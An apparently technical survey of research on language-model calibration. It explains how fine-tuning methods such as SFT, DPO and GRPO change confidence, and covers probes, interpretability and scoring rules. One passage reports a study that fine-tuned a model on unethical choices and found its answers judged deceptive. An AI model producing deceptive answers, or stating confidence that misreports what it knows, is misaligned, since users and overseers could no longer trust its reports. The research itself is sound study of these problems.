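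The method needs several attempts per question. With one attempt, the target is always 0 or 1, and with four or fewer, the models stayed overconfident. But the method can work without a checker. In one version, the success rate was the share of attempts that matched the answer of a teacher that had the solution. This raised Qwen's ECE only from 0.266 to 0.271 on chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use.

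The paper claims that CaOPD teaches a general skill of judging uncertainty, but the results on untrained tasks are weak. In three of four cases, the model was still more than 30 points overconfident. In the fourth, Qwen was trained on tool use and tested on chemistry. It stated 33.4% confidence but was right 44.3% of the time, and its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no more often than after ordinary SDFT (0.348 against 0.353). Learning its success rate on one task evidently didn't teach the model to recognise which answers were likely to be right on another.

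## The view that only some training methods raise confidence

Sharp targets, reward optimisation, raters' preferences and better-informed teachers can all raise confidence, but some fine-tuning has lowered it. When Xiao and colleagues trained overconfident models on single correct answers, the models became much less confident in their wrong answers. One possible explanation is that the effect depends on the training objective. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduce cross-entropy loss, which favours accurate probabilities, while RLHF, DPO and RLVR have objectives that don't. On this view, only particular methods raise confidence, and most released assistants have been trained with them.

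### Why the loss is lowest at the true frequencies

Take a group of questions that a model can't tell apart. Answer $y$ is right with frequency $q(y)$, and the model gives it a probability of $p(y)$. The average cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) + \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true frequencies, which training can't change. The second is the KL divergence between the true frequencies and the model's probabilities. It is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when they match. Statisticians call minimizing this loss maximum likelihood, because it makes the observed answers as probable as possible.

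This is why a model that generalises settles at 60% confidence on the 100 yes-or-no questions in the earlier example. Training lowers the model's confidence when it is above 60% and raises it when it is below.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use this argument to explain why SFT should produce calibrated models, provided that the training data represent the task. DPO also maximises a likelihood, but of the judges' choices, so a model can predict those choices well and still give its own answers far too much probability.

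### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by researchers at Apple, shows that calibration requires much less than matching the true frequencies exactly, which no real model does. If a model is miscalibrated in a regular way, a simple correction would lower its loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions and is right on 60% of them. Multiplying that probability by 0.643 on every question, then rescaling, brings it down to 60% and lowers the average loss by 0.023. If no such correction would lower a model's loss, the model can't be miscalibrated in this way.

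The Apple researchers prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that adjusts the top answer's probability based on that probability's current value would lower the loss.

The proof applies to an answer's meaning as well as its exact words, because the researchers add up the probabilities of all the ways to word the answer. They estimate this total by sampling 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and counting how many agree, so their measure is a form of sampled agreement.

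Pretraining scores a model only on predicting tokens, so it isn't obvious why it should calibrate the model's confidence in meanings. To make one answer less likely in all its wordings, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before the wording is determined. A second proof shows that this is easy if the model can estimate at each point how likely it is to end up giving its most common answer, because a small extra calculation then turns its existing token probabilities into the corrected ones. The model can do this without being able to identify the right answer.

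The remaining step relies on the conjecture that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The researchers can prove only weaker versions of this.

The researchers tested the idea with base versions of Qwen2.5 in five sizes. For each one, they trained a small add-on to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, how often the model would give each possible answer. The models answered in a word, in a sentence or after reasoning step by step, which made 15 combinations of size and answer style. The combinations in which the add-on predicted the model's answers well were also the well-calibrated ones. The add-on did worst when the model reasoned first, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it.

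### Where the prediction holds

The theory predicts calibration only for models that are trained with cross-entropy and answer without reasoning first. The Apple researchers tested this in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Even those with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more capable models were no better. But in the multiple-choice tests by Kadavath and colleagues, calibration improved with model size.

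Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Of the Mistral 7B versions, only the DPO one was badly miscalibrated. This also fits the theory, although it comes from a single line of models.

Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident, which was less expected. Confidence here is the share of a model's solutions that reach its most common answer, so it is 60% if 30 of 50 solutions agree and the other 20 give various other answers. But on school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on school mathematics, but they were overconfident on harder problems. So by this measure, even models tuned with rewards or preferences are not always overconfident.

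The theory may also explain why image classifiers trained with cross-entropy can be so overconfident. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often train past that point. Cross-entropy therefore protects calibration only while the loss on new data is still falling, and no longer does so once the model starts memorising its training data.

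The theory is also limited, strictly speaking, to questions like those in the training data. Pretraining data is broad enough that most tests nearly meet this condition, but a fine-tuning dataset of chat requests may contain little that resembles a trivia test. The researchers also expect TruthfulQA to be an exception, because its questions target common misconceptions.

### Three methods on the same data

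Two comparisons from early 2026 varied the training method. Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO, for 1,600 steps each, on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the chosen label's share of the total probability for all labels. For mathematics, and for trivia with and without supporting documents, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", a method similar to P(True).

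The accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC in the table are averages over all seven tasks. Trivia refers to the version without documents.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mean confidence, CommonsenseQA | Mean confidence, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 98% | 72% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 84% | 54% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 99% | 50% |
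| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 99% | 53% |

On CommonsenseQA, SFT lowered mean confidence by 14 points while accuracy rose by 5. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely ending for a passage, the model was slightly underconfident after SFT, with 87% confidence and 91% accuracy. These results are clear counterexamples to the claim that almost any fine-tuning raises confidence.

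Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, even though both lowered ECE. They attribute the lower ECE to gains in accuracy, and the results on the four classification tasks support them. On these tasks, the starting model's ECE was 89% to 96% of its error rate, where 100% would mean it was always certain. This rose to 94% to 98% after GRPO and 94% to 97% after DPO, so both methods brought the model closer to complete certainty. After SFT, it fell to 9% to 46%.

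On trivia, however, GRPO lowered mean confidence from 72% to 50%, slightly below the model's accuracy of 54%. Here the training also rewarded the model for judging its answers correctly. The best policy under such a reward is to say "Yes" with certainty when an answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" with certainty otherwise. The model came close to this policy. When the researchers sorted its answers into ten equal groups by confidence, one group had a mean confidence of 1% and was right 44% of the time, while the next group up had a mean confidence of 96% and was right 67% of the time. GRPO had made the model's confidence more extreme, raising it for some answers and lowering it for others.

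Such extreme values are hard to use. Xie and colleagues had the model consult documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the starting model went from consulting documents on 25% of questions to only 31%. The SFT version went from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often it consulted documents.

### A final answer that copies the reasoning

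Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found the same pattern with much less training data. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA and, separately, on 500 messages to label as safe or unsafe. The SFT versions gave their answer immediately, while the GRPO versions reasoned first. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to its final letter or label. Each cell gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, then ECE.

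| Model | Start | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 | 73.7%, 0.160 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 | 79.2%, 0.129 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |

SFT also lowered ECE on two related datasets that the models had not trained on. GRPO's smaller improvement again came from higher accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, ECE was 86% to 92% of the error rate at the start and 91% to 94% after GRPO.

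To find out why GRPO had a limited effect, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the starting models. In between 95% and 99.9% of the responses, the models gave the final answer a probability above 99%, whether or not the answer was right. GRPO therefore had almost no responses with moderate confidence to reinforce.

The researchers then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that came from another question and led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 100%. The final token evidently repeats the answer already reached in the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right.

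This diagnosis also casts doubt on the measurement. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and its reasoning leads to A six times and to B four times. If it assigns 99% probability to the final letter each time, token probability is 99% but sampled agreement is only 60%, because the uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model writes. Yaldiz and colleagues did not measure sampled agreement, so the GRPO models may have been less overconfident overall than their final tokens suggest. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because the SFT models had no reasoning to copy from.

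Their fix trains the final token with a cross-entropy loss and all the other tokens with GRPO. If the answer is right, the loss's target gives it a probability of 100%. If it is wrong, the target spreads the probability evenly over all the options. The researchers didn't push the probability of wrong answers towards zero, because the model might then reason its way to one answer and write another.

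ECE was lower than with ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.03 and 0.08, and accuracy changed by less than 3 points. SFT still had the lower ECE in nine of the 12. One reason may be that the repair's targets are themselves too high. For answers with a chance $q$ of being right and $K$ options, the average target is

$$q + \frac{1-q}{K}$$

If $q$ is 0.6, this is 68% with five options and 80% with two.

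### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

If the final token reveals little about a model's uncertainty, other points in the response may reveal more. In July 2026, Li and colleagues compared them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of mathematics problems in three ways: SFT on a larger model's correct solutions, GRPO, and on-policy distillation from the same larger model. Their confidence score for each token uses the $k$ likeliest options:

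$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i$$

The score rises as the probabilities become more concentrated. It is 1.39 when four options have 25% each, and 3.46 when one option has 97% and the others 1% each. Because the score is not a probability, it isn't comparable with accuracy. The study therefore shows how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, but it can't show whether the model is overconfident.

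The table gives averages over four mathematics tests. The AUROC column shows how well the model's confidence before reasoning predicted which problems it would solve. The last column is based on votes from only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote of the most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
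| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Distillation gave the best predictions of success before the model began reasoning. The GRPO model did worse than chance on all four tests, so it tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Reversing its score would have given an average AUROC of 0.68, so the score was still informative. These figures are uncertain because two of the tests have only 30 problems each.

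The researchers stopped solutions partway through when the model's confidence in them fell too low. This helped the SFT model most consistently. On a 2024 competition, its accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.9% with only 30% of the usual tokens. The GRPO model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.1% with half the usual tokens but fell back to 22.9% with 30%, because its right and wrong solutions look much alike early on.

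After reasoning, the order changed again. Filtering solutions by confidence raised the GRPO model's accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered that of the SFT and distilled models. Later in its reasoning, the distilled model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. Using only confidence from earlier in the reasoning reduced the loss, but majority voting still did better.

These results don't fit the claim that SFT preserves useful confidence and reinforcement learning destroys it. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, but it produced the most useful ranking of finished solutions in the one by Li and colleagues. The difference may come from where confidence was measured, since Li and colleagues averaged it over the whole solution instead of looking at a label or a "Yes".

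### What an overconfident starting model can show

All of these controlled comparisons began with models that were already instruction-tuned. Xie and colleagues note that GRPO was the last stage of Qwen3's original training, and their starting model was close to certain on every classification task. Yaldiz and colleagues call their starting models "base", but they used the released Qwen3 assistants, which were just as overconfident. Li and colleagues did not measure overconfidence. In the comparison by Proskurina and colleagues, however, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B had much worse calibrated token probabilities on MMLU than its base version.

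Cross-entropy pulls confidence towards accuracy, so it should lower the confidence of a model that starts out overconfident. The comparisons show that SFT can correct overconfidence, but they don't show that a calibrated base model would stay calibrated after SFT. They are also a poor test of whether GRPO raises confidence, because confidence that starts at 98% can hardly go higher. Even so, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports a clear upward trend in Qwen3-8B's average confidence during GRPO.

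Yaldiz and colleagues expect GRPO to make even a calibrated model overconfident. If the model assigned its final answer a well-calibrated probability of 0.7 after reasoning, each reward for a right answer would push that probability higher. They left testing this for future work.

The supervised training in these studies also differed from the kind that turns a base model into an assistant. Most of the targets were just labels, in the same format as the test, so the training data represented the task almost perfectly. Xie and colleagues also trained their model on examples of judging its own right and wrong answers. That probably helped on mathematics and trivia, but it can't explain the whole result, because the GRPO and DPO versions trained on the same judgments. SFT also produced good calibration on the classification tasks, where confidence came directly from the labels.

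The length of training may matter more than the method. The instruction-tuned model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on multiple-choice answers became nearly certain, and in one run its confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off at about 200 steps. Yaldiz and colleagues made five passes through 500 examples in batches of 32, or about 80 steps, and reported results from the checkpoint that did best on the test. Xie and colleagues went through their much larger dataset only about one and a half times. Both teams may have stopped before their models began to memorise the training data.

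None of the three comparisons measured stated confidence. Cross-entropy calibrates stated confidence only if the numbers in the training examples match the model's own accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested a supervised stage designed to calibrate stated confidence. This stage lowered ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 on the kinds of problems in the training data and from 0.469 to 0.255 on other kinds, while training that rewarded only correctness left the model miscalibrated. But on the other kinds of problems, AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model's confidence became more realistic on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

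### Evidence from base models

SFT looks worse in experiments that start from base models. When Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned three base models with ordinary cross-entropy, ECE rose in all three on the 42-language test. *Confident in a Confidence Score* also found that token probability rose more often than it fell during supervised training.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B at every stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The first two columns of figures are shares of all questions.

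| Latest stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence. The base model met that standard, but the SFT version did not. SFT also accounted for nearly half of the total fall in entropy. So in this recipe, supervised training on general requests made the model more confident and somewhat overconfident, and preference tuning increased both effects. RLVR made the model confident in many more answers but hardly changed the share of confident answers that were wrong.

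The differences between rows don't isolate the effect of the objective, because each stage started from the previous one and used different data. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of confident errors for the same base model, with 63 in this comparison and 38 in another.

The measure can also be misleading. In a similar series based on Mistral 7B, confident errors fell from 0.84% in the base model to 0.06% after SFT, apparently because the SFT version answered in full sentences, whose less predictable wording lowered the average token probability. They rose to 2.99% after DPO.

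The amount of preference tuning also matters, because even a method that can raise confidence without limit may do little in a short run. Huang and colleagues applied DPO to an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B that already made 1,615 confident errors. The number rose only to 1,630 after one pass through the data, but reached 2,409 after eight passes.

To settle the question, researchers would have to train copies of one calibrated base model with SFT, DPO, GRPO and on-policy distillation. All the copies would need the same questions and answer format, and either all or none should reason before answering. A brief shared training stage could teach them how to respond when asked for their confidence. The researchers would then track token probability, agreement among sampled answers and stated confidence throughout training, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

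If the training objective determines whether confidence diverges from accuracy, the SFT copy's token probabilities should stay close to its accuracy until its loss on new questions starts to rise, while the GRPO and DPO copies' probabilities should diverge much earlier. If stated confidence rose equally in every copy, the cause would have to be something they share, such as learning to answer as an assistant. None of these studies ran that experiment. Xie and colleagues kept the data the same but started from a tuned model. Huang and colleagues started from a base model, but their data changed at every training stage.

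## Does fine-tuning change what the model can tell about its errors, or only what it says?

Even if a model states 95% confidence in nearly every answer, its internal calculations may differ between the answers it gets right and those it gets wrong. That difference is an internal signal of likely error, which the model may or may not use when it states its confidence. If fine-tuning erases the signal, the model has to relearn which of its answers are doubtful. If fine-tuning changes only the stated confidence, developers could recover the signal and use it to correct that number. A base model's stated confidence may also never have depended on the signal, in which case fine-tuning could not have broken a link between them.

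### What each explanation predicts

If models sound certain because raters like certainty, their internal signal of whether an answer is right should survive fine-tuning. Rewarding confident wording changes what a model says without pushing it to change how it computes its chances of being right. Training a model to copy better-informed teachers should have a similar effect. A student that learns to write "99% sure" after every answer may still have the signal, but its stated confidence no longer depends on that signal.

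Label sharpness should also preserve most of what the model can tell about its errors, since enlarging all the scores roughly preserves the ranking of answers. Memorisation could do more harm by giving a badly fitting answer the same high score as a good one.

Optimising for reward is more likely than cross-entropy training to destroy information about errors, at least in the output. If ten sampled answers split six to four before training and all agree afterwards, the samples no longer show that the question is doubtful. That signal might remain inside the model, but rewarding correct answers does nothing in particular to preserve it. If the effect depends on the training method, token probabilities should stay informative under cross-entropy but might not under preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

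All of these explanations are therefore compatible with the signal surviving fine-tuning. Raters' preferences or imitation of teachers would be harder to use as explanations if the signal were lost, since both mainly concern what the model writes.

### Reading the signal with a probe

For each token it processes, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for an internal signal by fitting a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates from the activations $h$ how likely an answer is to be right:

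$$\hat p = \sigma(v \cdot h + b)$$

The probe learns the weights $v$ and the constant $b$ from answers already marked right or wrong. The model itself doesn't change.

Probes are often much better calibrated than stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe on a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model stated. But this comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on correctness labels and the stated probabilities were not corrected with them. AUROC, a fairer test, was nearly identical for the two (0.756 and 0.758). The stated probabilities therefore separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the probe did, and only their scale was wrong.

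In other cases, the model's stated confidence leaves out information that a probe can detect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes earlier work in which probes had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. But a probe can add little information. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used signals that need no probe, including a model's stated confidence, the probability of its answer and its own verdict on the answer, to predict whether its second attempt at a question would be right. These signals gave an AUROC of 0.915, and adding a probe raised it to 0.934.

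Stated confidence can also be almost unrelated to internal measures. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between them. Calibrating both separately within each group of results raised the correlation to 0.83, but mostly because some groups were harder than others.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) presents evidence that Gemma 3 27B stores information about its confidence just after the answer and retrieves it when it has to state a number, rather than making one up on the spot. The question is whether that information concerns the answer's correctness or something else.

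### The components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced high stated confidence to particular parts of two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured its leaning towards high numbers as

$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

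where $H$ is a set of numbers from 70 to 99, $L$ is a set from 0 to 30, and $z_c$ is the score the model gives to the first token of the number $c$.

For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the right answer. They then selected the cases where this change sharply lowered $D$, meaning that the model was surer of its own wrong answer than of the right one. For every connection between components, they multiplied the difference in its signal between the two versions by how strongly $D$ responded to changes in that signal. The product estimates how much the connection contributes to high confidence.

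The contributions were concentrated in a small part of each model, mostly in the middle and later layers. Of the ten components that contributed most on one question set, eight of Qwen's and seven of Llama's were also in the top ten on both other sets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced $D$ by 74% to 79%. For Qwen on PopQA, a set of factual questions, $D$ fell from 10.05 to 2.13, which means that a typical high number went from being about 23,000 times as probable as a typical low one to about 8 times.

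Zhao and colleagues then altered the top ten components while the model stated its confidence. They either replaced each component's activations with an average from the conversations that contained the right answer, or steered the model by subtracting part of the difference between the two versions. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence, with the best steering strength for each case. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google.

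| Model and test | Before | Activations replaced | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

Both interventions lowered ECE in every case, which is good evidence that these components help cause the high stated confidence. It is weaker evidence that the interventions uncovered a hidden signal of error. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration improved while the Brier score got worse, confidence must have become less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. Much of the improvement in ECE may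 come simply from the model stating lower confidence. Fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability, without changing the model's internals, gave a lower ECE than the best steering in all four cases that Zhao and colleagues compared.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers with other text. For example, when Qwen wrongly gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they substituted the correct answer ("politician"), a synonym for it ("political leader"), another wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). On average, these replacements lowered $D$ by 8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7, respectively. The components seem to respond to whether an answer is the one the model chose rather than whether it is true. This fits with *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which found that the activations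 that predict whether a model will commit to an answer are unrelated to those that predict whether the answer is right.

This conclusion is limited because it rests on selected cases. In some other cases, substituting the right answer raised the model's confidence, and the top ten components involved were entirely different. The stated confidence may therefore depend partly on whether an answer is correct, or at least on how plausible it is.

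### What was already there before fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show that fine-tuning created these components. The components could raise confidence just as much in the base models, or fine-tuning could have strengthened them. The researchers suggest comparing base models with versions from later training stages.

Miao and Ungar (2026) provide some evidence from base models in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They sampled 50 answers to each question from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and fitted a probe to predict the share that were right. The probe's output correlated with that share at 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction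 and 0 means no relation.

The link between the signal and the report was already weak before fine-tuning, although the similarity of 0.04 may understate it because the two probes used activations from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for confidence. When Miao and Ungar used a different method to measure both directions under the confidence prompt, the similarity reached 0.26. When the prompt asked the model to state its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that activations associated with high confidence tended to accompany wrong answers.

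Miao and Ungar also found a direction in the models' activations that controls stated confidence. They told base models to be more or less confident about the same questions, then took the average difference in activations between high and low stated confidence. Subtracting this direction from the activations of the fine-tuned versions reduced average stated confidence from 88% to 39% in Qwen, from 88% to 11% in Llama and from 63% to 38% in Mistral. At least part of the mechanism that sets stated confidence therefore comes from pretraining and survives fine-tuning.

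They conclude that tuned models may be overconfident because they fail to read out a signal of error that is still there. But the experiment transferred only the direction for stated confidence. It shows that this direction still controls the stated number after tuning, but not that the signal for correctness survived. A more direct test would apply a correctness probe from the base model to its tuned version and compare it with a probe fitted to the tuned version.

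In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) made this kind of comparison in six pairs of base and tuned models, but for judgments about text instead of the model's own errors. One task was to say whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and fine-tuning corrected their answers.

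On the other task, telling human-written German texts from AI-written ones, fine-tuning made the answers worse on average, by the equivalent of an AUROC falling from 0.50 to about 0.41. Probes could still separate the texts well. Fine-tuning can therefore improve or damage a model's use of information it already has. In the two models with checkpoints from each training stage, these judgments changed during SFT.

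Laubrock also showed that a small amount of training can change such judgments. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations improved the model's judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to judge human-written chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones. If confidence works similarly, a small number of training examples could make a model's stated confidence more accurate on some subjects and less accurate on others.

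Measures of confidence can also move in opposite directions during the same training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that after SFT, token probabilities tended towards overconfidence, while a measure based on how much repeated outputs varied tended towards underconfidence. A uniform rise in the model's internal certainty wouldn't produce that pattern.

### Narrow training without confidence scores

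Fine-tuning doesn't always raise a model's stated confidence that it is right. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on nearly 22,000 ethical dilemmas paired with the unethical choice. The training data contained no confidence reports. Before and after training, the model rated how likely each of its answers was to be correct and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged.

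On two tests not used in training, the model's rating for how firmly it could defend its answers rose by about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. Its rating for correctness, which is what stated confidence normally means, hardly changed. These averages cover only questions on which a monitoring model judged the answers deceptive both before and after training, so they may not apply to ordinary questions. Still, a vague prompt such as "how sure are you?" could mix the two ratings and show a rise even if the model's estimate of its accuracy stayed the same.

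### Whether models act on their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal confidence affects what it does. Four tuned models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then answered the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 64% to 69%. Its temperature-scaled token probabilities from the first round were a much better predictor of when it would abstain than question difficulty was.

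The researchers then changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly. Without intervention, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. It abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed the activations towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence.

The effect is large, but it partly results from how the researchers found the direction. They compared two groups of questions. In one, Gemma gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and in the other the difference was small. Moving the activations along that direction should therefore make abstaining less likely almost by definition. The predictions from the first round are more convincing evidence that confidence guides abstention, because the researchers measured confidence when the models had no option to abstain.

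Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models after accounting for token probability. Stated confidence and token probability were only moderately correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4). In Gemma, the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token probability, and much of the explained variation was specific to one measure or the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state.

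However, that state did not predict correctness any better. A probe on the same activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token probability. On these questions, Gemma's activations contained more information than its output about how confident it would be, but there was no sign that they contained more about whether it was right.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

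Researchers can also look for a signal by training a model to use it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories that were not in the training set.

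Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, and after training their predictions had a correlation of 0.73. But the researchers asked for a percentage before training and used a probe afterwards, so some of the increase may come from the change in method. Fitting a probe to each model without otherwise training it would have separated the two effects.

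The more important result is what the predictions followed. For each question, Yax and colleagues defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option. They defined consistency as

$$1 - \frac{\text{entropy}}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option, whether or not that option is right.

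Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 95% and divides the rest equally among three others. Its consistency is 0.82. If B is right, its accuracy is 0.95, and if another option is right, its accuracy is about 0.02. A prediction based on accuracy would distinguish these cases, but one based on consistency would be high in both.

On test questions close to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. When Qwen3.5 9B was trained and tested on different categories of arithmetic, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about subjects missing from its training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and many of its predictions were far too high on questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed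 consistency when the models were tested on medicine and academic subjects.

The models learned to follow their consistency early in training, and later learned how accurate they were on particular kinds of questions. Yax and colleagues compare the later stage to an outside observer learning from experience which subjects a model is good at. That knowledge doesn't transfer to unfamiliar subjects, whereas a model can estimate its consistency on any question. The pattern generally held across all ten models, which included base and tuned versions of two Qwen models, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause it.

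Other work also finds that probes lose some of their advantage on new material. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes' calibration gains did not reliably carry over to programming and factual questions outside the training data. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that probes on raw activations were strong on familiar data, but that more structured features held up better on unfamiliar data.

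### Errors a model makes every time

If the signal that carries over to new subjects is mainly consistency, a model may have no internal sign of an error it makes every time. Training text contains falsehoods, and Yax and colleagues argue that a model can learn a falsehood as firmly as a truth, with the same internal signal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) supports this. Neither its probe nor a model trained to state the probe's estimates could detect answers that were consistently wrong.

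A model can sometimes detect that something has gone wrong without using that information. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found clear traces of corrupted input in a model's activations, although the model did not use them in its final answer. A firmly held false belief is different, because there may be nothing unusual in the model's computation for it to detect.

The distinction between erasing the signal and changing the report is also less clear when a model's errors are consistent. Suppose a base model splits its answers 60/40 on a doubtful question and 95/5 on an easy one, and reinforcement learning turns both into 99/1. A confidence report based on how consistently the model answers would have distinguished the two questions before training. Afterwards, it would give 99% for both, even if it described the model's output perfectly. Jin and colleagues saw a milder version of this when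 GRPO narrowed the difference in token probability between right and wrong answers. Correcting the 99% on the doubtful question would require evidence from outside the model's current answers, such as marked answers to similar questions or the base model's probabilities.

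## Training objectives that reward honest confidence

Developers can also use answers marked right or wrong in training. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, but if the reward includes a proper scoring rule, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. Developers can also train a model on examples that state confidence accurately, teach it to answer less precisely when it is unsure, or rescale its confidence after training.

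### Why squared error makes honesty pay

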